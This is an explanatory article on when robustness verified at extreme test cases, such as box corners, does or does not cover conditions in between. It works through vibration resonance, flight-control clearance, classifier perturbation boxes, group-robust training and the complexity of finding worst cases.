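# When robustness verified at extreme test cases fails to cover the cases in between

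## What is an extreme-case test, and what is it taken to show?

An extreme-case test checks a system at the outermost conditions it has to withstand, such as the coldest and hottest days or the lightest and heaviest loads. The practice is common throughout engineering. Chip makers fabricate special wafers at the extremes of their manufacturing process, then run the chips at a range of voltages and temperatures. Aircraft makers calculate whether a flight controller stays stable when mass, balance and aerodynamics are all at the limits of what they think possible. Machine-learning researchers do something similar when they change every pixel of a picture by the largest amount they allow and check whether a classifier still recognises it.

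When the system passes at the extremes, people tend to conclude that it is also safe everywhere in between. Mathematicians can prove that this follows for some systems, but it does not follow in general, and a failure in between can be large.

### Conditions, requirements and worst cases

The *uncertainty set* is the set of all conditions under which the system must work. The term comes from robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics concerned with finding decisions that stay acceptable when the data are uncertain. If only a machine's running speed varies, the uncertainty set is an interval on a line. If a chip must work at any voltage in one range combined with any temperature in another, the set is a rectangle. Someone has to choose this set, and the guarantee covers only the conditions inside it. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) states that the decision maker is responsible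 for the consequences only when the actual data fall within the set.

The *requirement function* g assigns a number g(u) to each condition u, and the system passes at u when g(u) is at most zero. For example, if a shaft may bend by at most 3 millimetres, g(u) is the bend at u in millimetres, minus 3. If a system has several requirements, g can be the largest of their separate values, so that failing any one of them makes g positive.

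The *worst case* is the condition at which g is greatest. Engineers often use the phrase informally to mean the harshest-looking settings, with every parameter at its limit, but g may peak elsewhere. Finding the worst case is therefore an optimisation problem. For control systems, Kassarian, Sanfedino and colleagues (2025), in *Robust H∞ control and worst-case search in constrained parametric space*, rescale each uncertain parameter to run from −1 to 1 and look for the maximum over the resulting box.

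A set is *convex* if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points; a rectangle is convex and a crescent is not. An *extreme point* of a convex set is a point of the set that lies on no segment between two other points of the set. The extreme points of an interval are its two ends, and those of a rectangle, a box or any other flat-sided convex shape are its *corners*. Every point on the rim of a round disc is extreme, so a disc has infinitely many extreme points and they can't all be tested. Every other point of a convex set is an *in-between point*, whether it lies on an edge, on a face or inside.

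The *convex hull* of some points is the smallest convex set that contains them. If the points are nails in a board, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the nails. The hull of a rectangle's four corners is the whole rectangle, which is partly why testing only the corners seems complete.

Even when the extreme cases enclose all the conditions, whether the values of g at those cases bound its values in between depends on the shape of g. A function is *convex* if its value at a weighted average of two points never exceeds the same weighted average of its values at those points. In one variable, this means that the line segment between any two points on the graph never passes below the graph. The function u² is convex, as is a bowl-shaped function of two variables, but a hill-shaped one is not.

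A *corner check* tests the requirement only at the corners of a set and infers that it holds on the whole set. An engineer can establish that every tested condition passes by working through a finite list. The claim that every condition in the set passes covers infinitely many conditions, and amounts to saying that the maximum of g over the set is at most zero. This claim implies that the tested conditions pass, but inferring it from those tests requires an extra premise about how g behaves between the tested points, which people often leave unstated.

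### A machine that passes at both ends

Brown University's course notes *Vibrations* explain that a stable mechanical system left to itself vibrates at characteristic rates, called its natural frequencies, and that a force which pushes at one of those rates produces very large vibrations. A lightly damped machine on a springy mount behaves this way, as does a child's swing.

Let r be the running speed divided by the machine's natural frequency, and let z be the damping ratio, which measures how strongly friction and similar effects drain energy from the motion (at z = 1 the machine would just stop oscillating after a knock). A force of constant size pushes on the machine once per turn. The amplification A compares the resulting vibration with the distance the same force would move the machine if it pushed steadily in one direction. Open Educational Resources' *Forced Vibrations of Damped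 Single Degree of Freedom Systems* derives the formula from Newton's second law:

A(r) = 1 / √((1 − r²)² + (2zr)²)

Suppose z = 0.05, the machine must run at any speed from r = 0 to r = 2, and the mount tolerates an amplification of up to 3. The uncertainty set is then the interval from 0 to 2, with extreme points 0 and 2, and g(r) = A(r) − 3.

| r | A(r) | g(r) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −2.00 | pass |
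| 0.67 | 1.79 | −1.21 | pass |
| 1 | 10.0 | 7.0 | fail |
| 1.33 | 1.27 | −1.73 | pass |
| 2 | 0.33 | −2.67 | pass |

The vibration is well below the limit at both ends of the speed range, but more than three times the limit in the middle. At r = 1, the first term under the root is zero, so only the damping term, 2z = 0.1, remains, and the function equals 1/0.1 = 10. A straight line between the two ends of the curve has a height of about 0.67 at that speed, so the function is far from convex.

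The failing band runs from about r = 0.82 to r = 1.15, roughly a sixth of the whole range. But an engineer who added two evenly spaced tests between the end tests, at r = 0.67 and r = 1.33, would see all four pass.

One objection is that in many real machines the force comes from an unbalanced rotating part and grows with the square of the speed. Open Educational Resources gives a different curve for that case. It starts at 0 instead of 1 and is about 1.33 at r = 2, but it still has a peak in the middle and reaches 10 at r = 1. The limit of 3 does not carry over directly, because this curve measures vibration relative to a different reference value.

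A vibration engineer would not make this mistake, because resonance is standard textbook material and the response curve shows which frequencies to test. The risk is in systems whose response curve nobody has plotted.

### Why people test the extremes anyway

One reason to test only the extremes is that it takes less computation. In *Linear Stability Analysis of an INDI Pitch-Rate Controller under Model Mismatch*, Schenk, Ducard and Onder (2026) tuned the pitch controller of a tilt-rotor drone, an aircraft that takes off vertically and then flies on wings. They let three physical properties vary by 25 per cent either way: how slowly the actuator responds, how strongly the control surface pitches the aircraft, and the aircraft's moment of inertia. Setting each property to its lower or upper limit gives eight combinations, the corners of a box. They had to score each controller in a large grid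 of candidates under every test condition, so using only eight conditions kept the computation down. The paper describes the chosen controller as the best over the eight corners, not as a formal optimum over the interior of the box.

Extreme-case testing also relies on the intuition that harsher conditions are harder to withstand. For example, a shelf that holds fifty kilograms will hold thirty. When this intuition is right, as it very often is, a single test at the harsh end covers everything milder. But it needs a scale on which "harsher" has a meaning. Running speed is not such a scale for the vibrating machine, because the danger comes from a match between two frequencies, which can occur anywhere in the speed range.

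Theorems support this habit for some problems. Suppose a lorry carries 40 crates of one kind and 25 of another, and the weight of each kind is known only to within a range. The total load is 40 times one uncertain weight plus 25 times the other. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) shows that if a requirement of this linear form holds at all the extreme points, it holds throughout their convex hull. With one uncertain weight, this is because the graph of the load is a straight line, so the load is never higher between the two ends than at the higher end. Convexity of g is also enough, as are some weaker conditions. People who learned to check corners on problems like the lorry learned a correct method, but they go wrong when they apply it to a system that lacks the property it depends on.

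Kassarian and colleagues, who work on spacecraft control, say that engineers in industry commonly test a limited number of combinations of the parameter bounds, typically 100 to 1,000. They object that this misses any worst case between the tested points. Unlike random sampling, it also gives no statistical guarantee.

### An image classifier as a system under test

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture as a list of numbers and outputs one *score*, also called a logit, for each possible class. The list has one brightness value per pixel, or three if the picture is in colour. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. Here f(x, k) is the score of class k on image x.

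The uncertainty set here is a *perturbation box*, which contains every image in which each number differs from the original by at most some small amount epsilon. If a picture had only two pixels, the box would be a square centred on the original image, with sides of length 2 × epsilon. At its four corners, each pixel would be brighter or darker by exactly epsilon. The box for a real picture is defined the same way but has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Mathematicians call it an L-infinity ball. Epsilon is a modelling choice rather than a physical tolerance like those on the drone's properties. Researchers usually pick it small enough that a person would hardly notice the change.

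The requirement is that the correct class keep the highest score at every point of the box. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, illustrate it with a handwritten 7: the property holds if the score for "7" exceeds every other score for every perturbed image in the box. As a requirement function, with c for the correct class and x′ for a perturbed image,

g(x′) = (the highest f(x′, k) among the wrong classes k) − f(x′, c)

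Suppose that on some perturbed image the class "7" scores 5.1, "1" scores 3.8 and every other digit scores less. Then g = 3.8 − 5.1 = −1.3, and the classifier passes at that image. If another perturbation raises "1" to 5.4 and leaves "7" at 5.1, g is 0.3 and the classifier has made a mistake. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) also uses the wrong score minus the true score and counts a value above zero as a failure. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, subtract the wrong score from the true score and require the smallest value over the box to stay above zero. The two conventions give different results only when the true score exactly ties with the highest wrong score.

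Like the machine on its mount, the classifier has a set of conditions and a function g, and the question is whether g rises above zero anywhere in the set. But the classifier's g has no one-line formula that somebody could plot. Melis and colleagues note that finding the exact worst case over the box is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every instance.

### Two ways to miss a failure

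A corner check can miss a failure at an untested corner, or one that lies between corners even though every corner passes.

In the early 2000s, two teams analysed the same flight controller for a research version of the Harrier, the British jump jet, and each ran into one problem. The industry's standard check tested combinations of minimum and maximum values for five uncertain properties, three of them aerodynamic.

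In *Harrier Aircraft Control Law Clearance Analysis Using a Bifurcation-Based Method*, Lowenberg and Jones found failures in combinations of extreme values that the standard check had not tried. That check had cleared the controller at all seven flight speeds in the study. It always applied all three aerodynamic uncertainties together, and the rules of the exercise narrowed the range of each uncertainty when several acted together, on the argument that they would rarely all be extreme at once. Lowenberg and Jones also considered applying only some of the uncertainties, with less narrowing. They found stability margins of 0.93, 0.91 and 0.93 at three of the seven speeds, where any margin below 1 is a violation. They partly credit their method of focusing on the angles of attack where trouble was most likely. But each property they varied was at one end of its permitted range, so a longer list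 of extreme cases could have caught these failures.

In *Clearance of the VAAC Harrier CL002 Flight Control Law Using μ-Analysis Techniques*, Bates, Kureemun and Mannchen compared the corners with a search that could pick any point in the box. At three speeds, the worst case was not at a corner. At 110 knots, with each property rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the standard check of the corners put the worst case at −1 for the moment of inertia and +1 for the centre of gravity. The wider search put it at 0.09 and 0.14, close to the middle of both ranges. The true margin was smaller than the corner check had indicated, although Bates and colleagues do not report that it broke the limit. The result is evidence that the worst case can lie away from the corners in a realistic aircraft model, but it is weaker evidence than the vibrating machine that a design can pass at every corner and still fail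 between them. A heat exchanger studied in process engineering provides an example of such a failure.

Testing more corners, or choosing them better, will fix the first problem but not the second. The vibrating machine has only two extreme points, and it had already passed at both.

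## When do the extreme cases decide the whole set?

### Convex requirements

If the requirement function is convex and the uncertainty set has flat sides, a system that passes at every corner passes everywhere. The proof is short. Let the set be a *polytope*, a flat-sided convex shape with finitely many corners c₁, …, c_M. Every point u of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners:

u = λ₁c₁ + … + λ_M c_M

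The weights λ are all at least zero and add up to 1. The definition of convexity covers averages of two points, and applying it repeatedly extends it to any number of points, so

g(u) ≤ λ₁g(c₁) + … + λ_M g(c_M) ≤ the largest of g(c₁), …, g(c_M)

The last step holds because a weighted average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it. So if g is at most zero at every corner, it is at most zero at u, and u was an arbitrary point.

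Diehl (2026), in *Robust Optimization*, gives this proof in a course on optimal control, along with a picture of what goes wrong without convexity. A diamond has to stay above a curve. Its corners lie one unit to the left, right, top and bottom of its centre, and g at any point of the diamond is the height of the curve there minus the height of the point. If the curve is valley-shaped, g is convex and the four corners settle the matter. Diehl also tries a hill-shaped curve, whose height at horizontal position z is −z/2 − z²/2 − z⁴/16. With the centre of the diamond at (1, 0), the values are:

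| Point of the diamond | g | Result |
|---|---|---|
| left corner (0, 0) | 0 | pass |
| top corner (1, 1) | −2.06 | pass |
| right corner (2, 0) | −4 | pass |
| bottom corner (1, −1) | −0.06 | pass |
| (0.5, −0.5), halfway along the lower left edge | 0.12 | fail |

The hill bulges through the straight edge between two corners that both clear it.

Checking the extreme points is enough for warehouse costs. In each period a firm pays either to store surplus stock or to make up a shortage, so its cost is the larger of two linear functions of demand. The total over several periods is therefore convex in the uncertain demands. Gorissen and den Hertog (2011), in *Robust Counterparts of Inequalities Containing Sums of Maxima of Linear Functions*, point out that the worst case for such a total is always at an extreme point. They found that many earlier papers had added up each period's separate worst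 case, even where no single sequence of demands could produce all of them. Suppose u lies between −1 and 1 and the total is max(u, 0) + max(−u, 0). Each term can reach 1, so adding the separate worst cases gives a bound of 2. But the terms can't both be 1 at once, and checking u = −1 and u = 1 gives the true maximum of 1.

### Sets without corners

A convex function on a disc has its maximum on the rim, even though a disc has no finite list of corners. This is a case of *Bauer's maximum principle*, which Heinz Bauer published in 1958. Under this principle, a continuous convex function on a compact convex set reaches its maximum at some extreme point of the set. In ordinary space, *compact* means that the set is bounded and includes its boundary. The condition matters because the speeds strictly between 0 and 2 form a convex set with no extreme points.

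In finite dimensions, the proof for polytopes works almost unchanged, because every point of a compact convex set is a weighted average of finitely many extreme points. Bauer's principle also covers infinite-dimensional sets, such as a set of probability distributions, but the proof there needs more advanced tools. If an uncertainty set is a disc, the principle lets an engineer search only the boundary circle instead of the whole disc.

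### The weakest condition that works on every segment

Checking the corners is also enough under quasiconvexity, a weaker condition than convexity. A function is *quasiconvex* if its value anywhere between two points never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, give the example √|u|. This function is not convex, since it is concave on each side of zero, but its highest value on any interval is at one of the ends.

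*Quasiconvex Functions I* (Border, 2019) gives an equivalent definition of quasiconvexity, which is that for every number L, the points where g is at most L form a convex set. This makes the corner check easy to prove. If g is quasiconvex, the conditions at which the system passes form a convex set. If this set contains all the corners, it also contains their convex hull, which is the whole polytope.

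Quasiconvexity is the weakest condition on g that guarantees, for every segment and every limit, that a system passing at both ends also passes everywhere in between. Suppose g is not quasiconvex. Then there are points a and b with a point m between them where g(m) is greater than both g(a) and g(b). If the limit is at least the larger of g(a) and g(b) but less than g(m), the system passes at a and b but fails at m.

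For one particular limit, the extreme cases decide the whole set exactly when the passing set is convex. The vibrating machine passes in two separate bands of speed, so its passing set has a gap and is not convex. If the mount could tolerate an amplification of 11, the machine would pass at every speed, and the two end tests would give the right answer even though the curve has the same hump.

Bauer's principle also holds for quasiconvex functions. Stenger, Gamboa and Keller (2019), in *Optimization of Quasi-convex Function Over Product Measure Sets*, relied on this result and wrote that a textbook proof for convex functions carries over unchanged. Ball (2023), in *Bauer's Maximum Principle for Quasiconvex Functions*, shows that one step of that proof fails and proves the result with a different argument. A convex function that reaches its maximum strictly inside a segment must also reach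 it at both ends, whereas a quasiconvex function need only reach it at one.

The sum of two quasiconvex functions may not be quasiconvex, which is a drawback in practice. On the interval from 0 to 1, u increases and −u² decreases, so each is quasiconvex and has its maximum at an endpoint. Their sum, u − u², is zero at both ends and 1/4 in the middle. So if one source of error is worst in the cold and another is worst in the heat, an engineer can't conclude that the total error is worst at one of the two extremes. The conclusion does follow if both errors are convex functions of temperature, because sums of convex functions are convex.

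### Boxes, one coordinate at a time

Many engineering formulas multiply uncertain quantities, such as pressure and area to get force. These products are usually not convex, but many are *multi-affine*, meaning that the function is a straight line in each variable when the others stay fixed. Checking the corners of a box is enough for these functions too.

Suppose we start at any point in the box and vary only the first coordinate. Along that coordinate g is a straight line, so it is at least as large at one end of the range as at the starting point. We move to that end, then do the same with the second coordinate, and so on. After the last coordinate we are at a corner, where g is at least as large as it was at the start. No point in the box can therefore be worse than the worst corner. Moving each coordinate to the end where g is lower shows that the minimum is also at a corner.

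Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, use this result on SHAP scores, which measure how much each input feature contributed to a classifier's decision. The score depends on how common each feature is in the population, and analysts may know those frequencies only to within a range. If the features are yes-or-no and independent of one another, the score is multi-affine in the frequencies. In one of their examples, with three features of frequencies p, q and r, the score of the third feature is

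r(3p + 3q − 4pq) / 6

Suppose q = 1, p lies between 1/3 and 1/2, and r lies between 1/3 and 2/3. The score then runs from 5/36 to 8/27, or about 0.14 to 0.30. The maximum is at the corner where p is lowest and r is highest. If q were 0, the score would rise with p, and the maximum would move to the highest p. The worst case of a multi-affine function is always at a corner, but it may not be obvious which one, and the number of corners doubles with every added variable.

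The proof uses only the fact that, along each coordinate separately, g never exceeds the larger of its two end values. So it also works for a function that is convex, or merely quasiconvex, in each variable on its own. Stenger and colleagues prove a more general version in which each "coordinate" is itself a set of probability distributions.

Multi-affine functions also have a stronger property. Their value at any point of a box is a weighted average of their values at the corners. *Time-Constrained Temporal Logic Control of Multi-Affine Systems* (2012) attributes this result to Belta and Habets (2006). On the square where x and y both run from 0 to 1, the weights are (1 − x)(1 − y) for the corner (0, 0), x(1 − y) for (1, 0), (1 − x)y for (0, 1) and xy for (1, 1). Measuring a multi-affine function at the corners is therefore enough to calculate it everywhere else in the box.

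### Why it has to be a box

The argument changes one coordinate while holding the others fixed, and not every uncertainty set allows that. Suppose x and y are the shares of two ingredients in a mixture, so that x + y = 1. The uncertainty set is then the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and raising x lowers y. The function xy is multi-affine, but it is 0 at both ends of this segment and 1/4 at the midpoint. If xy must not exceed 0.2, the system passes at both extreme points and fails at the midpoint.

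*Using Gradual Numbers to Analyze Non-Monotonic Functions of Fuzzy Intervals* (Untiedt and Lodwick, 2007) works through the same example in the form x(1 − x), with x between 0 and 1. The function's true range is 0 to 1/4. Checking only x = 0 and x = 1 suggests that the function is always zero, while treating the two appearances of x as separate variables, each between 0 and 1, gives a range of 0 to 1.

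Treating linked variables as independent replaces the segment with the whole square around it. This is safe, because the square contains every condition that can occur, but it can greatly overestimate the worst case. The corner (1, 1) gives xy = 1, four times the true maximum, and a designer who relied on it might reject a good system. A designer who tests only the ends of the segment may underestimate the worst case and accept a bad system. So before trusting a corner check on a formula with products, an engineer has to ask whether the uncertain quantities vary independently.

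### Monotone requirements

Sometimes one test is enough. A beam bends more as the load on it grows and less as the beam gets thicker. If the load and the thickness each have a range, the worst case is the heaviest load on the thinnest beam, because increasing the load or reducing the thickness from any other combination can't make the beam bend less.

Functions like this are *monotone*, meaning that increasing any one variable moves g in only one direction. The curve can have any shape, including jumps, as long as it never reverses. We rely on this condition when we assume that a shelf that holds fifty kilograms will hold thirty. Designers can build some neural networks to satisfy it.

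The direction of each variable's effect also has to be the same for all values of the other variables. If x and y both run from −1 to 1, the product xy rises with x when y is positive and falls with x when y is negative. If larger values are worse, the worst cases are still at corners, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but an engineer can't find them by choosing the harsher end of each range separately.

Two tests can't establish monotonicity, because it is an assumption about the whole range. The vibrating machine shakes less at r = 2 than at r = 0, so someone with only those two measurements could easily believe that the vibration falls steadily with speed.

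### Which way the curve has to bend

Convexity helps when a quantity must stay below a limit. When it must stay above one, convexity is the wrong property.

A power cable hangs between two pylons. Let u run from −1 at one pylon to 1 at the other, and let the cable's height be 6 + 4u² metres. This function is convex, and the cable is 10 metres high at each end and 6 metres high in the middle. If the cable must stay below 11 metres, checking its height at the two pylons is enough. But if it must stay at least 7 metres above a road, it meets the requirement at both pylons and is a metre too low in the middle.

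Written as a requirement function, the lower limit is g(u) = 7 − (6 + 4u²) = 1 − 4u². The minus sign makes the function curve downward, whereas the original quantity curves upward. In general, for checking the corners to be enough for a lower limit, the quantity itself should be *concave*, which means that its negative is convex. Strength, clearance and safety margins usually have lower limits, so an engineer relying on the corner check needs to show that they are concave, not convex.

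Checking a quantity against both an upper and a lower limit this way requires it to be both convex and concave, and few functions other than straight lines are. Multi-affine functions on a box avoid this problem because their maximum and minimum are both at corners. Monotone functions on a box also avoid it, since their maximum and minimum are at opposite corners.

Checking the corners can miss the worst case when g is hill-shaped, even though this is one of the easiest worst-case problems to solve by other means. Any local maximum of a concave function on a convex set is also the global maximum, so a search that moves uphill until it can climb no further will find the true worst case. Diehl counts this among the favourable cases for exact robust design. For the cable, such a search would go straight to the middle of the span.

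### Several requirements at once

Most systems have more than one requirement. If all of them must hold, g is the maximum of the separate functions g₁, …, g_k, and g is convex if each of them is. Boyd and Vandenberghe list taking the maximum among the operations that preserve convexity. The corner check still works because each requirement has a convex set of passing conditions, and the system passes where all these sets overlap. A segment with both ends in the overlap lies inside every set, and so inside the overlap. The same argument works for quasiconvex requirements.

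If only one of several requirements has to hold, g is the smallest of the separate functions and can lose the property. Suppose a machine needs at least one of its two oil pumps to work. The first works when the oil is at 40°C or below, and the second when it is at 60°C or above. If T is the oil temperature in °C, the separate functions are g₁ = T − 40 and g₂ = 60 − T, which are both straight lines.

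| Oil temperature | g₁ | g₂ | Smaller of the two | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C | −40 | 60 | −40 | pass |
| 50°C | 10 | 10 | 10 | fail |
| 100°C | 60 | −40 | −40 | pass |

Checking only the extreme temperatures would be enough for each pump's requirement on its own, but for the two together it misses the gap between 40°C and 60°C, where neither pump works. Backup systems often have this kind of either-or requirement, as do plants whose operators can choose a different setting for each condition.

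### Mixtures of known groups

In machine learning there is a question that a corner check answers correctly however complicated the model is. Suppose that a classifier has to name the birds in photographs, and that the photographs fall into known groups, such as waterbirds pictured over water and waterbirds pictured over land. The developers know the classifier's error rate on each group but not how often its users will meet each one. If a share q₁ of the photographs comes from group 1, q₂ from group 2 and so on, the average error is

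E = q₁E₁ + q₂E₂ + … + q_m E_m

Here E₁ is the error rate on group 1, and so on. The shares are uncertain, but each is at least zero and they add up to 1, so the possible mixtures form a polytope, which for three groups is a triangle. At each corner, all the photographs come from one group. Because E is linear in the shares, its maximum over all possible mixtures equals the error rate on the worst single group.

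Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a training method on this fact in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, trains a model to do as well as possible on its worst group instead of on average. They tested it on three datasets. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land, with only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images. CelebA contains celebrity faces, which the model classifies by hair colour. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, which the model classifies by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the percentage of test examples the models classified correctly.

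| Dataset | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO with early stopping, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 60.0 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 94.8 | 41.1 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 82.5 | 65.7 | 77.7 |

*Early stopping* means ending training before the model fits its training data perfectly. It was essential on two of the datasets. Without it or a similar restraint, group DRO left worst-group accuracy unchanged on CelebA and raised it by less than a point on MultiNLI.

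If the measured rates are accurate, the ordinary Waterbirds model will be right at least 60 per cent of the time on any mixture of its four groups. This holds even though a neural network is far from linear, because the predictor and the groups stay the same and only the proportions change. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, prove that any predictor does exactly as badly on its worst mixture as on its worst group.

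The group error rates have to come from data the model wasn't trained on. The ordinary Waterbirds model classified all its training images correctly, so a bound calculated from those images would have implied perfect accuracy on every mixture.

The result also depends on measuring plain average error. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, 2026) allows an optional penalty that grows as the mixture moves away from equal shares. Average error is linear in the mixture, so subtracting a convex penalty gives a concave function, whose worst case can lie between the extremes. For instance, if two groups have the same error, the penalised worst case is the even mixture.

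### A new group between the known ones

A bound on every mixture of the known groups doesn't cover a group that lies between them, because mixing two groups is different from averaging their features.

Suppose a diagnostic model misdiagnoses 5 per cent of thirty-year-old patients and 5 per cent of seventy-year-olds. It will also misdiagnose 5 per cent of any mixture of the two groups. A clinic with equal numbers of each has patients with an average age of 50, but none of them is 50. The clinic's error rate therefore doesn't constrain the error rate for fifty-year-olds, which could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. To bound it, the developers would need to know how the model's error changes with age, and the mixture formula doesn't imply that this change is linear, convex or monotone.

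Rosenfeld and colleagues define interpolation between groups as changing the groups' proportions, and mention interpolation between two individual samples as a separate possibility. They doubt that interpolating samples would mean much for complex data such as images, since a pixel-by-pixel average of two photographs rarely looks like a real photograph. They suggest that, given a model of how the images arise, interpolating that model's parameters would be more natural.

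*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) enlarges the set of mixtures by letting some weights fall below zero while they still add up to 1. With two groups at error rates of 10 and 4 per cent, weights of 1.5 and −0.5 give 15 − 2 = 13 per cent, which is worse than either group. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the maximum is still at a corner of the enlarged set. But the calculation uses only the errors on the known groups, so it gives no guarantee for the fifty-year-olds. Other work, such as *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), allows for uncertainty about the make-up of each group as well as its share.

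## How many extreme cases are there, and must each be checked?

A mixture of four known groups has only four extreme cases, so a developer can check every one. The number of corners of a box doubles with each uncertain parameter, from 2 for one parameter to 4 for two, 8 for three and 2^n for n.

| Uncertain parameters | Corners of the box |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10^15 |
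| 3,072 | a number with 925 digits |

The last row is the perturbation box around a 32-by-32-pixel colour image with three brightness values per pixel. At a million tests per second, testing every corner would take about a second for the 20-parameter box and about 36 years for the 50-parameter box. The 100 to 1,000 combinations that Kassarian and colleagues describe as typical in industry can cover every corner only if there are nine parameters or fewer.

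Mathematicians call the task of listing a polytope's corners *vertex enumeration*. For a box the task is simple but long.

Removing conditions from the set can make the list of extreme cases even longer. Suppose three parameters each run from −1 to 1, and an engineer who thinks they will never all be extreme at once limits the sum of their absolute values to 2. This cuts off all eight corners of the cube, but the smaller shape has twelve corners, each with two parameters at a limit and the third at zero. With 20 parameters and a maximum total of 10, there are about 189 million corners, 180 times as many as the full box has.

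For an ellipsoid, which is a stretched ball, the list would never end, as with a disc.

### One sum instead of a million tests

If the requirement is linear in the uncertain data, nobody needs to list the corners of a box. Let

g(u) = b + a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ

and let parameter i lie within a half-width hᵢ of its midpoint mᵢ. Moving that parameter a distance d from its midpoint changes g by aᵢd, which is at most |aᵢ|hᵢ. The parameters of a box vary independently, so all these changes can reach their maximum together:

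worst g = g(m) + |a₁|h₁ + … + |aₙ|hₙ

The worst corner has each parameter at its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and at its lower limit if its coefficient is negative.

Suppose the lorry with 40 crates of one kind and 25 of another also has an uncertain safe capacity. Then g is the load minus the capacity.

| Uncertain quantity | Midpoint (kg) | Half-width (kg) | Coefficient in g | Largest increase in g (kg) |
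|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a crate of the first kind | 20 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Weight of a crate of the second kind | 30 | 2 | 25 | 50 |
| Capacity of the lorry | 1,700 | 50 | −1 | 50 |

At the midpoints, g = 800 + 750 − 1,700 = −150. The worst case is −150 + 40 + 50 + 50 = −10, so the lorry is safe with 10 kilograms to spare. Testing the corner with the heaviest crates and the weakest lorry gives the same result, 840 + 800 − 1,650 = −10. The formula replaces eight corner checks with three terms added to the midpoint value. For the small colour picture, it would have 3,072 terms.

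A similar formula works for ellipsoids, even though they have infinitely many extreme points. If the three half-widths are the half-axes of an ellipsoid, the total increase is the square root of the sum of the squared individual increases, or about 81, so the worst g is about −69. This is milder than for the box because the ellipsoid leaves out the box's corners. *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles* (Mutapcic and Boyd, 2009) gives the general formula. In control theory, Kharitonov's theorem reduces one kind of stability check to four polynomials, however many coefficients are uncertain.

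In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) use a linear constraint from PILOT4, a standard test problem with 1,000 variables, to show how much the worst case can matter. The constraint requires a weighted sum of some of the variables to be at least 23.4, and a commercial solver's solution meets it exactly. All but one of the 28 weights look like measurements or estimates, so they supposed that each of those 27 could be wrong by up to 0.1 per cent. The resulting box has about 134 million corners. But 20 of the 27 weights multiply variables that are zero in the solution, so the worst-case shortfall is a sum of seven terms. It comes to 104.9, about 450 per cent of the required amount.

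The solution can fail even when the errors don't all go in the most harmful direction. With errors drawn at random from the same range, it still violated the constraint about half the time, and in 18 per cent of the trials the shortfall was more than 150 per cent of the required amount.

### Why convex requirements are harder

For a convex requirement on a box, the worst case is at a corner, but there is no general formula for which one. Finding it is NP-hard, because the *maximum cut* problem, which is itself NP-hard, can be written in this form.

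Suppose a host has to seat guests at two tables and wants to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. Give each guest i a number uᵢ between −1 and 1, and let

g(u) = the sum of (uᵢ − uⱼ)²/4 over all quarrelling pairs i, j

This function is convex because it is a sum of squares of linear functions. It therefore reaches its maximum over the box at a corner, where each guest's value is either −1 (the first table) or 1 (the second). A pair at different tables adds 1 to the sum and a pair at the same table adds 0, so the maximum of g is the largest number of pairs the host can separate. For three guests who have all quarrelled with one another, the maximum is 2. A fast method for maximising any convex function over a box would solve every seating puzzle of this kind quickly.

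Multi-affine functions are no easier. Replacing each term with (1 − uᵢuⱼ)/2 leaves its value at every corner unchanged and makes g multi-affine.

Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve, and NP is the class for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. A fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, such as maximum cut, would give one for every problem in NP. So if P and NP are different, no fast algorithm finds the exact worst case of every convex function on a box. Most researchers believe P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow listed the question among those that AI had not solved (*Another Step Towards Optiland*, on the blog Computational Complexity).

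Even if P and NP are different, an algorithm for an NP-hard problem might take much less than exponential time. Researchers rule this out for many problems by assuming the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which is about 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem asks whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables, is satisfied. The hypothesis is that, for some c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time on the hardest inputs. If it is true, many other problems, including maximum cut, also need exponential time.

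In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the hypothesis, and Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported by it. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that those bounds may still be true, and that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for some other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem. The NP-hardness of convex maximisation never depended on the hypothesis.

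The refutation also doesn't change what engineers can compute in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

An engineer who only needs to show that g stays below a limit can use an upper bound instead of the exact maximum. For maximum cut, semidefinite programming quickly gives a bound that is at most about 14 per cent too high. The *unique games conjecture*, which OpenAI's AI proved in 2026, implies that guaranteeing a smaller error is NP-hard. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture has similar consequences for many other optimisation problems.

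### Designing against a short list of scenarios

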